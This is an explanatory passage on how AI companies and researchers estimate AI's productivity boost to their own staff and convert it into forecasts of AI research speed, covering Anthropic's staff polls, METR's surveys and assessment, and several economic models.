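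"More done" also counts work of little value. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and said that 27% of that work would not have happened otherwise, so about 16% of everything they did was extra work. If someone's output rose from 100 units to 150, roughly 24 of the 50 added units would be tasks that nobody would have done without Claude, such as interactive dashboards and long-postponed tidying of code.

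Anthropic also notes that the survey was not anonymous (it began by asking for a name), so staff may have given flattering answers about their employer's product. It adds that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that people may have misremembered how productive they were a year earlier. Anthropic considers the survey result roughly consistent with a 67% rise in pull requests per engineer when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. But Chen and Stratton found that firms adopting agents submitted more code without finishing noticeably more tasks.

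In February 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 16 staff in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. A reader's comment under the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the results. Staff estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. Without the single answer of 700%, the mean would have been about 115%.

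In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and a problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

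The largest figure comes from a poll about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave its staff in late February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model put the average gain at about 4x compared with no AI. The average was a geometric mean, which gives a few very high answers less weight than an ordinary average would. Anthropic said the figure was "consistent with our own internal experience", but did not give the question it had asked.

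Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) did so nine days later. The poll was an informal one on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and 130 people chose to answer. It asked how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without AI, counting only core projects that their team would have worked on anyway. It said a quick estimate was fine, and the options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more.

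Respondents could not answer 4x, because the options went from 3x to 5x. Half of the options were 3x or higher, and none let respondents say that AI had slowed them down. People who are unsure may take the middle of a scale as a guide to what is normal, and the middle of this one was between 2x and 3x. The 2025 scale had no option for "three times as productive".

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Highest option | Typical answer |
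|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 staff | How much more they get done in the same time | More than 100% | 1.5x (mean) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from Opus 4.6 | – | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 staff | Extra output on core projects in the past week | 20x or more | 4x (geometric mean) |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed and value uplift | – | 3x for speed, 1.4x–2x for value (medians) |

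Claude improved greatly between August 2025 and March 2026, so some of the rise in Anthropic's figures is probably real. But the scale, the instructions and the type of average also changed. One commenter divided 4 by about 2.5 and concluded that Mythos Preview raised productivity 59% more than Opus 4.6. The 4 is a geometric mean from 130 volunteers, while the 2.5 is an ordinary mean from 16 people. An ordinary mean is always at least as high as a geometric mean, so the gap between the two surveys' answers would be larger than 59% if both used the same type of average.

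METR used the same wording to ask about three dates, which makes the trend easier to interpret. The median estimate of value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. Respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, so they relied on memory for the earliest, and the steady rise may partly reflect a belief that AI must have been getting more useful.

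Anthropic is highly uncertain about the 4x figure from its poll, though it thinks the poll is somewhat useful for tracking change over time. It doesn't expect quick reactions to such a question to be reliable, especially since staff may have moved to different kinds of work as models improved. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than 4x, but still finds the claim plausible.

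Anthropic also has evidence that answers change when people look more closely. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, several people claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what was first claimed. It also asked 18 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, because that had happened with the previous model.

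It is unclear whether Anthropic has continued the poll. It did not survey staff about Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview, and the *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) has no section on a staff survey.

### Whether 4x and 1.55x can both be right

Greenblatt wrote his criticism before Anthropic published the question. He mainly complained that readers could not tell what the 4x meant. He thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff work four times as fast at everything. If it were, he would expect full automation of AI research much sooner. His own low-confidence guess for this kind of speedup, called serial labour acceleration, was about 1.55x. He also believed that Anthropic staff who had thought about the definitions would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

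The two figures could both be roughly right because they measure different things. Suppose that without AI, someone spends half of a 40-hour week writing and testing code, and the other half on meetings, reading and deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the same work takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.6x. Someone answering a quick poll about output on core projects may well have been thinking of the coding half.

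A commenter on the essay describes a related mistake. People who have just received a much better model think of the tasks that used to take most of their time and don't yet notice the ones that take most of it now. In the commenter's example, coding has shrunk from half the working week to a fifth, and the work that fills the other 80% is no faster than before. Anthropic ran the poll within about five weeks of giving staff Mythos Preview, when this mistake is most likely.

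Greenblatt's 1.55x is also an estimate, based on using the models and talking to Anthropic staff, so it may depend on whom he talks to. He welcomed the details that Anthropic later published, but they didn't include anything that would settle the disagreement, such as how long people spent on the question or what Anthropic's leaders would answer if someone defined the terms for them.

Estimates for the whole company are lower again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20% on a podcast in the same month that 16 of its staff gave a median of 2x, according to another comment under the essay. Amodei was probably describing the company's overall pace, which depends on more than individual productivity.

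### Whom to ask

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable AI has made their colleagues' work. METR expects their answers to be more grounded and less biased because they are closer to decisions about paying for AI tools. The evidence for this is mixed. The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the result of METR's 2025 trial were further off than the participating developers, and students who predicted other students' finishing times erred in the opposite direction from those students. Managers also rely partly on what their staff tell them.

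Greenblatt would rather hear from staff who understand the definitions well and are interested in forecasting AI, even if they are not a representative sample. They would be less likely to confuse four times the coding speed with four times the value. But people in a small group who read the same essays probably also make the same mistakes, like energy experts who have read the same papers. They may even start with a belief about how fast AI is progressing and choose an uplift estimate that fits it. METR's staff are the closest thing to such a group, and nobody knows whether their low answers were the most accurate or only the most cautious.

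A company could put different parts of the question to staff and managers. Staff know how they spent their time but may overrate projects they enjoyed, while managers have a better view of which projects mattered. Staff could list what they did in a week and what they would have dropped without AI, and managers could then rate the value of each item without knowing which ones AI had helped with. This would show how much of a person's output was low-value work, such as websites nobody needed. Staff would still have to guess what they would have done without AI.

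Greenblatt also suggests that an outside organisation run the surveys, using the same questions at every AI company. This would remove differences in wording, and staff might answer more frankly if their employer could not see who said what. METR would like to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies, because the answers of Anthropic's staff can't be compared directly with those of the academics and engineers METR recruited.

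### Better questions and real stakes

METR asked every respondent all of its value questions, so people could make their answers match. If a random half had answered only the months question and the other half only the copies question, any difference between the medians larger than chance would have come from the wording. Anthropic could test its answer options the same way, by randomly showing some people a scale that stops at 3x and others one that goes up to 20x.

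Asking the same people the same question a week later would show how noisy their answers are. If many people moved from 2x to 5x although their work had not changed, individual answers would be too unreliable for comparing teams, though the median of several hundred might still be stable. The gap should be short because AI models improve within months, which could change people's answers for real reasons.

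METR also wants to survey the same people again in later years, so it could compare the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 with what they report that month. People who know their forecasts will be checked may answer more carefully. But both figures are self-reports, so if people overrate AI equally in both years, their forecasts will look accurate.

Asking about money is another way to make people think harder. METR asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. If pay matched the value of a person's work, this would imply that they produced 71% as much without AI, an uplift of 1.4x. But pay usually doesn't match that value, because most of the gain goes to the employer. Answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their whole salary. METR had no salary data, so an AI model estimated each person's pay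 from their employer and location.

The question was also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by exaggerating. METR suggests making it real by taking away people's AI access for a month with some probability. In one standard method, each person names the smallest payment they would accept for losing access, and the researchers then draw an amount at random. If the amount is at least as high as the person's figure, the person receives it and loses access; otherwise nothing changes. People do best by naming their true figure, because a higher one can lose them a deal they wanted and a lower one can commit them to a deal they would regret. METR also suggests asking employers, who receive most of the benefit, and asking workers about other tools for comparison.

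A company could also get the missing comparison by using a lottery to decide who loses AI for a month. It could then compare their work with that of colleagues who kept AI, and with what both groups had predicted. A month is long enough for people to drop the tasks that are only worth doing with AI, which the task-by-task trials did not allow. The test would be expensive. If AI doubles the value of someone's work, the company loses half of what that person would have produced in each month without it.

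## How do individual estimates become an estimate of overall research speed?

If AI tools made everyone at an AI company four times as productive, the company's models would not improve four times as fast. Some work would take as long as before, researchers would still have to wait for chips to run experiments, and part of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs, whose size doesn't depend on how fast researchers work. To turn a figure like the 4x from Anthropic's staff poll into a progress multiplier, the factor by which the company's overall rate of progress changes, a forecaster has to allow for each of these limits, and most of those allowances are also judgements.

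### Bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a job helps less the more time the other parts take. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by 1.8x, and making it instantaneous speeds up the job by 2x. The same limit applies to organisations. Anthropic found that once its staff were submitting far more code, human review became a bottleneck. Its staff also came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

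Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but a company whose coding became much faster would reorganise its work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much reorganising would help if AI made coding about 100 times as fast. They guessed that the company could gain 1.5x to 3x by giving all its compute to one project at a time, 1.2x to 2x by running smaller experiments, 1.2x to 2x by wasting less compute on bugs, and 1.1x to 1.5x by designing more informative experiments. It might lose up to a fifth of its speed because copies of the same AI share blind spots. Multiplied together, these guesses give 5.8x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5x.

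Tasks that only people can do may hold back the rest even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so doing some of them much faster is of limited use while others stay slow. In this model, better technology makes AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do and reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. Only the second effect removes the bottleneck. Someone who reports a 4x gain could mean either effect, and the two have different implications for future progress.

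AI systems that do research use chips that could have run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If coding agents took a fifth of the chips used for experiments, and research speed scaled with experiment compute to the power of 0.45, research would slow by about 10% before counting the agents' help.

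### From 4x to 1.76x

Ryan Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research essay that questioned Anthropic's 4x, converts serial labour acceleration into overall progress in a few lines. He starts with a company whose staff work X times as fast and have X times as much compute for experiments. Everything in its laboratories then happens X times as fast, so its algorithms also improve X times as fast. A Cobb-Douglas function has this property if its exponents add up to 1, and Greenblatt's best guess is

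algorithmic progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If staff become four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or 2.14x.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which carry on at their usual pace. So

overall progress = 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.76x

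The result describes the rate of progress at one moment. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so a permanent 4x gain in labour would not keep progress at 1.76 times its old rate.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. They change the result as follows:

| Labour's exponent | Algorithmic progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour gain needed to double overall progress |
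|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

Even if staff's 4x estimate were exactly right, overall progress could be a third faster or more than twice as fast, depending on an exponent that is also a judgement.

The result also depends on the one-third share assigned to training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that training runs account for about half of progress. With that split, 4x labour makes overall progress 1.57x as fast, and doubling its speed takes 7.4x labour. How easily labour and compute can substitute for each other matters too. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead of the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, Greenblatt's 1.76x falls to 1.47x. If it is 2, the figure rises to 1.94x. Whitfill and Wu got elasticity estimates of 2.58 and about zero from the same companies, so their data can't narrow this range.

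Company budgets offer another way to estimate the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if doubling every input doubles research effort, and a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put labour's exponent near 0.33, at the low end of Greenblatt's range. But like Whitfill and Wu's estimates, this figure depends on managers' beliefs.

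Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer for both would help check Greenblatt's starting point. Since adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones, doubling both should give somewhat less than twice the progress. If many managers said it would give much more than twice, their other two answers would deserve less trust.

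### Anthropic's tenfold gap

Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a warning sign of dangerous acceleration. When it published the 4x figure in April 2026, it estimated that AI's effect on its staff would have to be roughly ten times larger than observed to reach that doubling. Taken literally, this means about 40x. With Greenblatt's central numbers, 40x labour would make progress 5.4 times as fast. For 40x labour to only double progress, labour's exponent would have to be about 0.25, lower than anything Greenblatt finds plausible.

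Anthropic may have meant something else by "uplift". If the real serial labour acceleration was 1.55x, as Greenblatt guesses, ten times as much would be 15.5x, and an exponent of 0.33 would be enough to make the claim correct. Greenblatt also suggests that staff might answer 40x to an informal poll when progress had only doubled, because such a poll mostly captures impressions. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it disagrees with Greenblatt about how research works or only about what "uplift" means. Greenblatt wants the company to publish its model or let someone outside review it.

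### Starting from code instead of opinions

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researchers' gains from what they produced. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity. Kwa asked what the gain would be if the new code were as good and concise as the old.

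Suppose research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else a researcher does. The exponent on code is then the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If that share was half, and AI did nothing for the other half of the job, the gain is

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83x

This is larger than the 2x limit from Amdahl's law because researchers in this model can substitute extra code for other work, for example by running an extra analysis instead of spending longer deciding which to run.

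Kwa then allowed code and other work to be better or worse substitutes, using the same general formula that economists use for labour and compute. The answer hardly changed:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | How much faster people must now code | Share of time they now spend coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
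| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people respond to faster coding by spending more time on everything else, so they could only have produced eight times the code by becoming extremely fast at it. That large speed-up makes up for the low value of each extra line. If code is a good substitute, people move most of their time into coding, so a modest speed-up can explain the eightfold increase, but each extra line is worth more.

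The two effects cancel almost exactly by coincidence. The first-order effect of the elasticity disappears when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and 8x is close to that. If output had risen 20-fold, the method would give 3.4x with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x with an elasticity of 2. Kwa's method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing.

The method also relies partly on opinion. Kwa assumed that coding took up half of working time because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 2x if coding had been a third of the job and 3.5x if it had been 60%. Anthropic could determine the actual share from records of how its staff used to spend their time.

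### Why the true gain could be below 2x

Kwa lists three ways in which the eightfold increase in code per person could mislead. The first is verbosity, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task with AI. If Anthropic's staff now write 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is a rough central estimate, the increase after adjusting for verbosity is 4.4x. But verbosity probably can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and later to eight times.

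Much of the new code may also be worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x. Adjusting for verbosity as well lowered it to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Some of the extra code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which may earn money without advancing research.

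Researchers may also spend too much time coding because they enjoy coding with AI. This is a problem for the method, which infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it. METR's first trial found that developers kept using tools that were slowing them down, though Anthropic's staff have far more experience with AI than those developers had.

Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents is probably above 2x, with a central estimate of 2.5x. He thinks help with other work would add to it. If AI made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83x would become 3.2x. His colleague Nate Rush finds a 2x gain plausible but thinks a single metric can't justify Kwa's confidence. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.5x. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x, almost the same as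 Greenblatt's guess.

Putting Greenblatt's 1.55x, Kwa's 2.5x and the poll's 4x through Greenblatt's conversion gives these figures for overall progress:

| Labour uplift | Labour's exponent 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 2.5x | 1.21x | 1.44x | 1.60x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |

The 1.18x in the top row is within Dario Amodei's estimate of 15–20%. Kwa's own conversion gives higher figures because it leaves out the last step. He estimates that a doubling needs an uplift of about 3.5x, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3x, but 3.5x would double only algorithmic progress, and training runs would still grow at their old pace.

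A company's research can move quickly even if the multiplier from AI is modest, because its compute may also be growing. Kwa gives the example of a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its researcher uplift reaches 3.5x. Its research would then go about 5.1 times as fast as before, although AI's help alone would only have doubled it.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) links these steps in a simulation over time. As AI improves, it automates a growing share of coding tasks, and the model combines human and AI work into total coding labour. It takes roughly the square root of that total, because many workers in parallel are worth less than a few very fast ones. It then calculates how many experiments the company can run from coding labour and experiment compute, which it treats as slight complements. It multiplies the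 number of experiments by research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. Research effort improves algorithms, with diminishing returns, and better algorithms improve the AI, which automates more tasks.

Some inputs to the model come from measurements. The date at which AI can do all of a company's coding depends mainly on METR's data on how long a coding task AI systems can finish. Other inputs are the project's own estimates, including how much AI speeds up coding today, how much research would slow with a tenth of the compute, and how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. The project's 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to about 200x.

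The estimates of research taste also depend on judgement. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. For their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight researchers, who put the gap between a company's best and median staff in choosing experiments at 3.25x. The project also compared its assumptions about taste with a survey that had only 12 respondents.

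This ratio affects whether progress speeds up by itself after AI takes over all the research. In the model's median case, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone takes 20% longer than the last, so progress slows unless compute or coding makes up for it. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. With everything else unchanged, raising the 3.7x to about 5.3x would be enough to make this true of the median case too. An error of that size would not be unusual in a survey of eight or twelve people.

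Forecasters can also adjust survey answers before using them in a model. In late 2024, the AI Futures Project asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up their company's algorithmic progress, and they said about 1.1x to 1.2x. The project's forecast used 1.05x, partly because it had a different baseline year. The forecasters also thought that people tend to confuse faster staff with faster progress, as at least two respondents seemed to have done. Greenblatt corrects for the same confusion with an exponent, but the forecasters did it by intuition, so nobody can check the size of their correction.

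### How errors build up

Greenblatt's conversion reduces the effect of some errors in staff estimates. If the true labour uplift is 2x and staff report 4x, they are off by a factor of 2, but the estimate of overall progress is 1.76x instead of 1.31x, which is off by a factor of only 1.34. The error shrinks because the exponent on labour uplift is below 1 and a third of the progress doesn't depend on staff. A forecaster may therefore learn more from a better estimate of the exponent than from a better staff survey.

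Errors grow when a forecaster multiplies several estimates together. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how much faster algorithms would improve with an AI that matched the best human researchers but was 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast. Multiplying a list of gains gave 417x, with a 90% range of 130x to 1,900x, which they set aside because it felt too high. A chain of survey results and guesses gave 26x, and the Forethought interviews, after adjustments, gave 24x. They were surprised that the last two agreed and settled on 25x.

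The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same 2.5x for making all staff as good as the best, taken from the survey of eight researchers. The chain also starts from a 7x speed-up that depends on Kokotajlo and Lifland lowering a poll answer from 0.6x to 0.4x. Without that adjustment, the 7x would be about 14x and the final 26x about 52x.

Feedback can magnify errors further, because a model that overestimates today's speed-up will also predict better AI next year, and so a larger speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast of when AI would automate coding had this problem. The AI Futures Project's newer model puts the date three to five years later, and the project attributes about two of those years to AI speeding up research less before full automation. Part of this correction accounts for diminishing returns. In the old model, a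 lasting 2x gain in research doubled the growth rate permanently. Allowing for experiment compute added about one more year.

Large models also make it harder to see which guess is responsible for a result. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Kwa's METR model has eight, so it is easier to see what each one does. But it leaves out details such as research taste, which may make some errors harder to notice.

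Cunningham and colleagues use reported gains to ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Past data suggest that making algorithms e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think the figure has been rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also puts current gains below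 the threshold and newer systems probably close to it, but describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

The 9% figure depends directly on the multipliers engineers report. If they reported 4x when the true multiplier was 2x, the correct figure would be 4.5%. For the correct figure to be 15%, engineers who reported 2x would have to be getting about 3.2x.

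## How much weight should these estimates get in forecasts of automated AI research?

Staff estimates supply much of what outsiders know about work inside AI companies, but people have misjudged their gains in some trials. Forecasters who model AI progress therefore often correct these estimates for their usual error, then combine them with other evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

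### Correcting a report of 4x

In a poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that they produced 4 times as much in March 2026 as they would have without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their output by the same factor, the corrected figure is 4/1.5, or about 2.7 times.

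The forecaster also had some belief before seeing the poll, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose it was 1.5x, a figure chosen here only for illustration. Uplifts multiply, so the arithmetic is easier in logarithms, where 2x and 0.5x are equally far from no effect. Give the prior a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, which means a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between 1.0x and 2.2x. Give the corrected report a standard deviation of 0.6, or a two-thirds chance of 1.5x to 4.9x. Bayes' rule then weights each figure by one over its squared standard deviation:

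weight on the report = (1/0.6²) / (1/0.6² + 1/0.4²) = 0.31

ln(combined estimate) = 0.69 × ln 1.5 + 0.31 × ln 2.7 = 0.59

combined estimate = e^0.59 = 1.8x

An estimate of 4x moves the forecaster from 1.5x to 1.8x, with a 90% range of 1.0x to 3.1x. The answer stays well below 4x mainly because of the prior. The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions. The last column assumes that staff understate their gains by about a third, as the freelancers in the GitHub Copilot trial did.

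| Prior | Staff overstate by 1.5 times | Staff are accurate | Staff understate by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x, standard deviation 0.4 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.3x |
| 1.5x, standard deviation 0.8 | 2.2x | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| 2.5x, standard deviation 0.4 | 2.6x | 2.9x | 3.3x |

The prior therefore needs as much scrutiny as the correction, and it should rest on separate evidence. Using Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x as the prior would count some of the same opinions twice, because Greenblatt formed it partly by talking to Anthropic staff.

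The width of the prior matters most when estimating the chance of a large effect. By Greenblatt's conversion, staff would need an uplift of about 5.3x to double the company's overall rate of progress. With the narrow 1.5x prior and the 1.5 correction, the chance that they had already reached 5.3x is about 1 in 1,800. With the wider prior, it is about 1 in 30, although the central estimate rises only from 1.8x to 2.2x.

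### Why one trial's correction transfers poorly

The factor of 1.5 comes from a trial of 16 developers. METR's 95% interval for the true effect implies that they overstated their speed by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7, which would reduce 4x to between 2.3x and 3.1x. That range accounts for chance variation within the trial, but not for differences between the trial and Anthropic's poll.

The trial and Anthropic's poll differ in many ways. The trial's developers estimated how much time they had saved on particular tasks, while Anthropic's staff estimated their extra output on core projects. Most of the developers were new to the editor they used, whereas Anthropic's staff use Claude all day. Kwa (2026) attributes part of the developers' mistake to inexperience. If so, a correction of 1.5 would be too large for Anthropic. But it might instead be too small, because Anthropic's staff were judging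 their employer's product in an informal, voluntary poll.

Respondents may also have already lowered their own estimates. METR suspects that its staff did so because they knew about the 2025 trial, and dividing their answers by 1.5 would then correct them twice. Applying the same factor to METR's whole 2026 survey, where the median value uplift was between 1.4x and 2x, implies that the typical technical worker gained between nothing and a third from that year's much better tools. A gain near a third is possible, but no gain at all is hard to reconcile with how reluctant developers had become to work without AI.

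Using a single factor also means assuming that people exaggerate by the same proportion whether the true gain is small or large. The two coding trials suggest otherwise, since developers reported fairly similar gains even though the true effects were very different.

### Learning the correction from more cases

With enough cases, a forecaster could estimate the relationship between stated and true gains instead of assuming it. Economists do something similar with hypothetical choices. In *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) estimate the relationship between what people say they would do and what they actually do across a range of situations, then use it to predict behaviour in a situation that hasn't arisen. Badly biased answers can still be useful, provided the bias is regular and carries over to the new situation.

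For AI uplift, the two trials provide only two pairs of true and estimated figures. Participants in METR's trial had a true uplift of 0.84x and estimated 1.25x, while those in the Copilot trial had a true uplift of 2.3x and estimated about 1.5x. On a straight line through those points on logarithmic scales, a reported 4x corresponds to a true uplift of more than 200x. That figure isn't credible, but it comes from the same data as the correction to 2.7x, with one assumption changed. Researchers would need perhaps dozens of pairs, covering different tools and kinds of work, to choose between the two corrections.

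Another approach is to find out which people estimate well. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, scores experts on questions whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert scores about 0.6 if four of the 20 answers fall outside the 5th-to-95th percentile range, two on each side, and about 0.0001 if ten do, five on each side.

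An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off can get no weight. The panel's answer is an average weighted by these scores.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested performance weights on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the panel on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. That is a good record, but the held-out questions resembled the ones used to set the weights, and the studies could not show that the same experts were best on the questions nobody could answer yet.

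A company could easily test AI researchers on ordinary facts, such as how many experiments a team ran last month, how long its code reviews took, or what share of its projects missed their deadlines. Counterfactual questions with known answers are much rarer. One comes from METR's comparison of two Claude models on a fixed research task, where the newer model made people 1.8 times as fast. People who have used both models could estimate that ratio before seeing the result. A researcher who does well on these questions deserves somewhat more trust about the effects of AI tools, but the increase should be smaller for estimates of what would happen with ten times the compute.

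Surveying more people is easier than either method, but it only removes noise. If everyone shares a bias with standard deviation b on a logarithmic scale, and individuals scatter around it with standard deviation s, then for n people

typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

If b is 0.5 and s is 0.8, one person's answer is typically wrong by a factor of 2.6. The average of 16 people's answers is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7, and averaging 130, the number in Anthropic's poll, gives about the same error. The 0.6 in the worked example therefore mostly represents uncertainty about how wrong Anthropic's staff were as a group, and polling the whole company would barely reduce it.

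### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, METR had a chance to compare Anthropic employees' opinions with company records. Its assessment ran for eleven weeks, from August to October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The evidence consisted of performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

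METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |
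| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. This figure comes from models' test results and depends little on self-reports. Tests have weaknesses too, since they cover well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of them. METR says the lower 1.4x could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

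METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is itself a counterfactual estimate, and no benchmark can check it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Surveys and interviews probably mattered more to the 80% than to the 1.9x, but outsiders can't tell how much because some of the evidence is redacted. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. It includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and what Bot Mutiny calls key intermediate measures. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR's judgement draws on more kinds of evidence than a staff poll does, and comes from people who don't work for the company. But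 nobody has scored the 80% estimate, so readers who accept it are taking it on trust.

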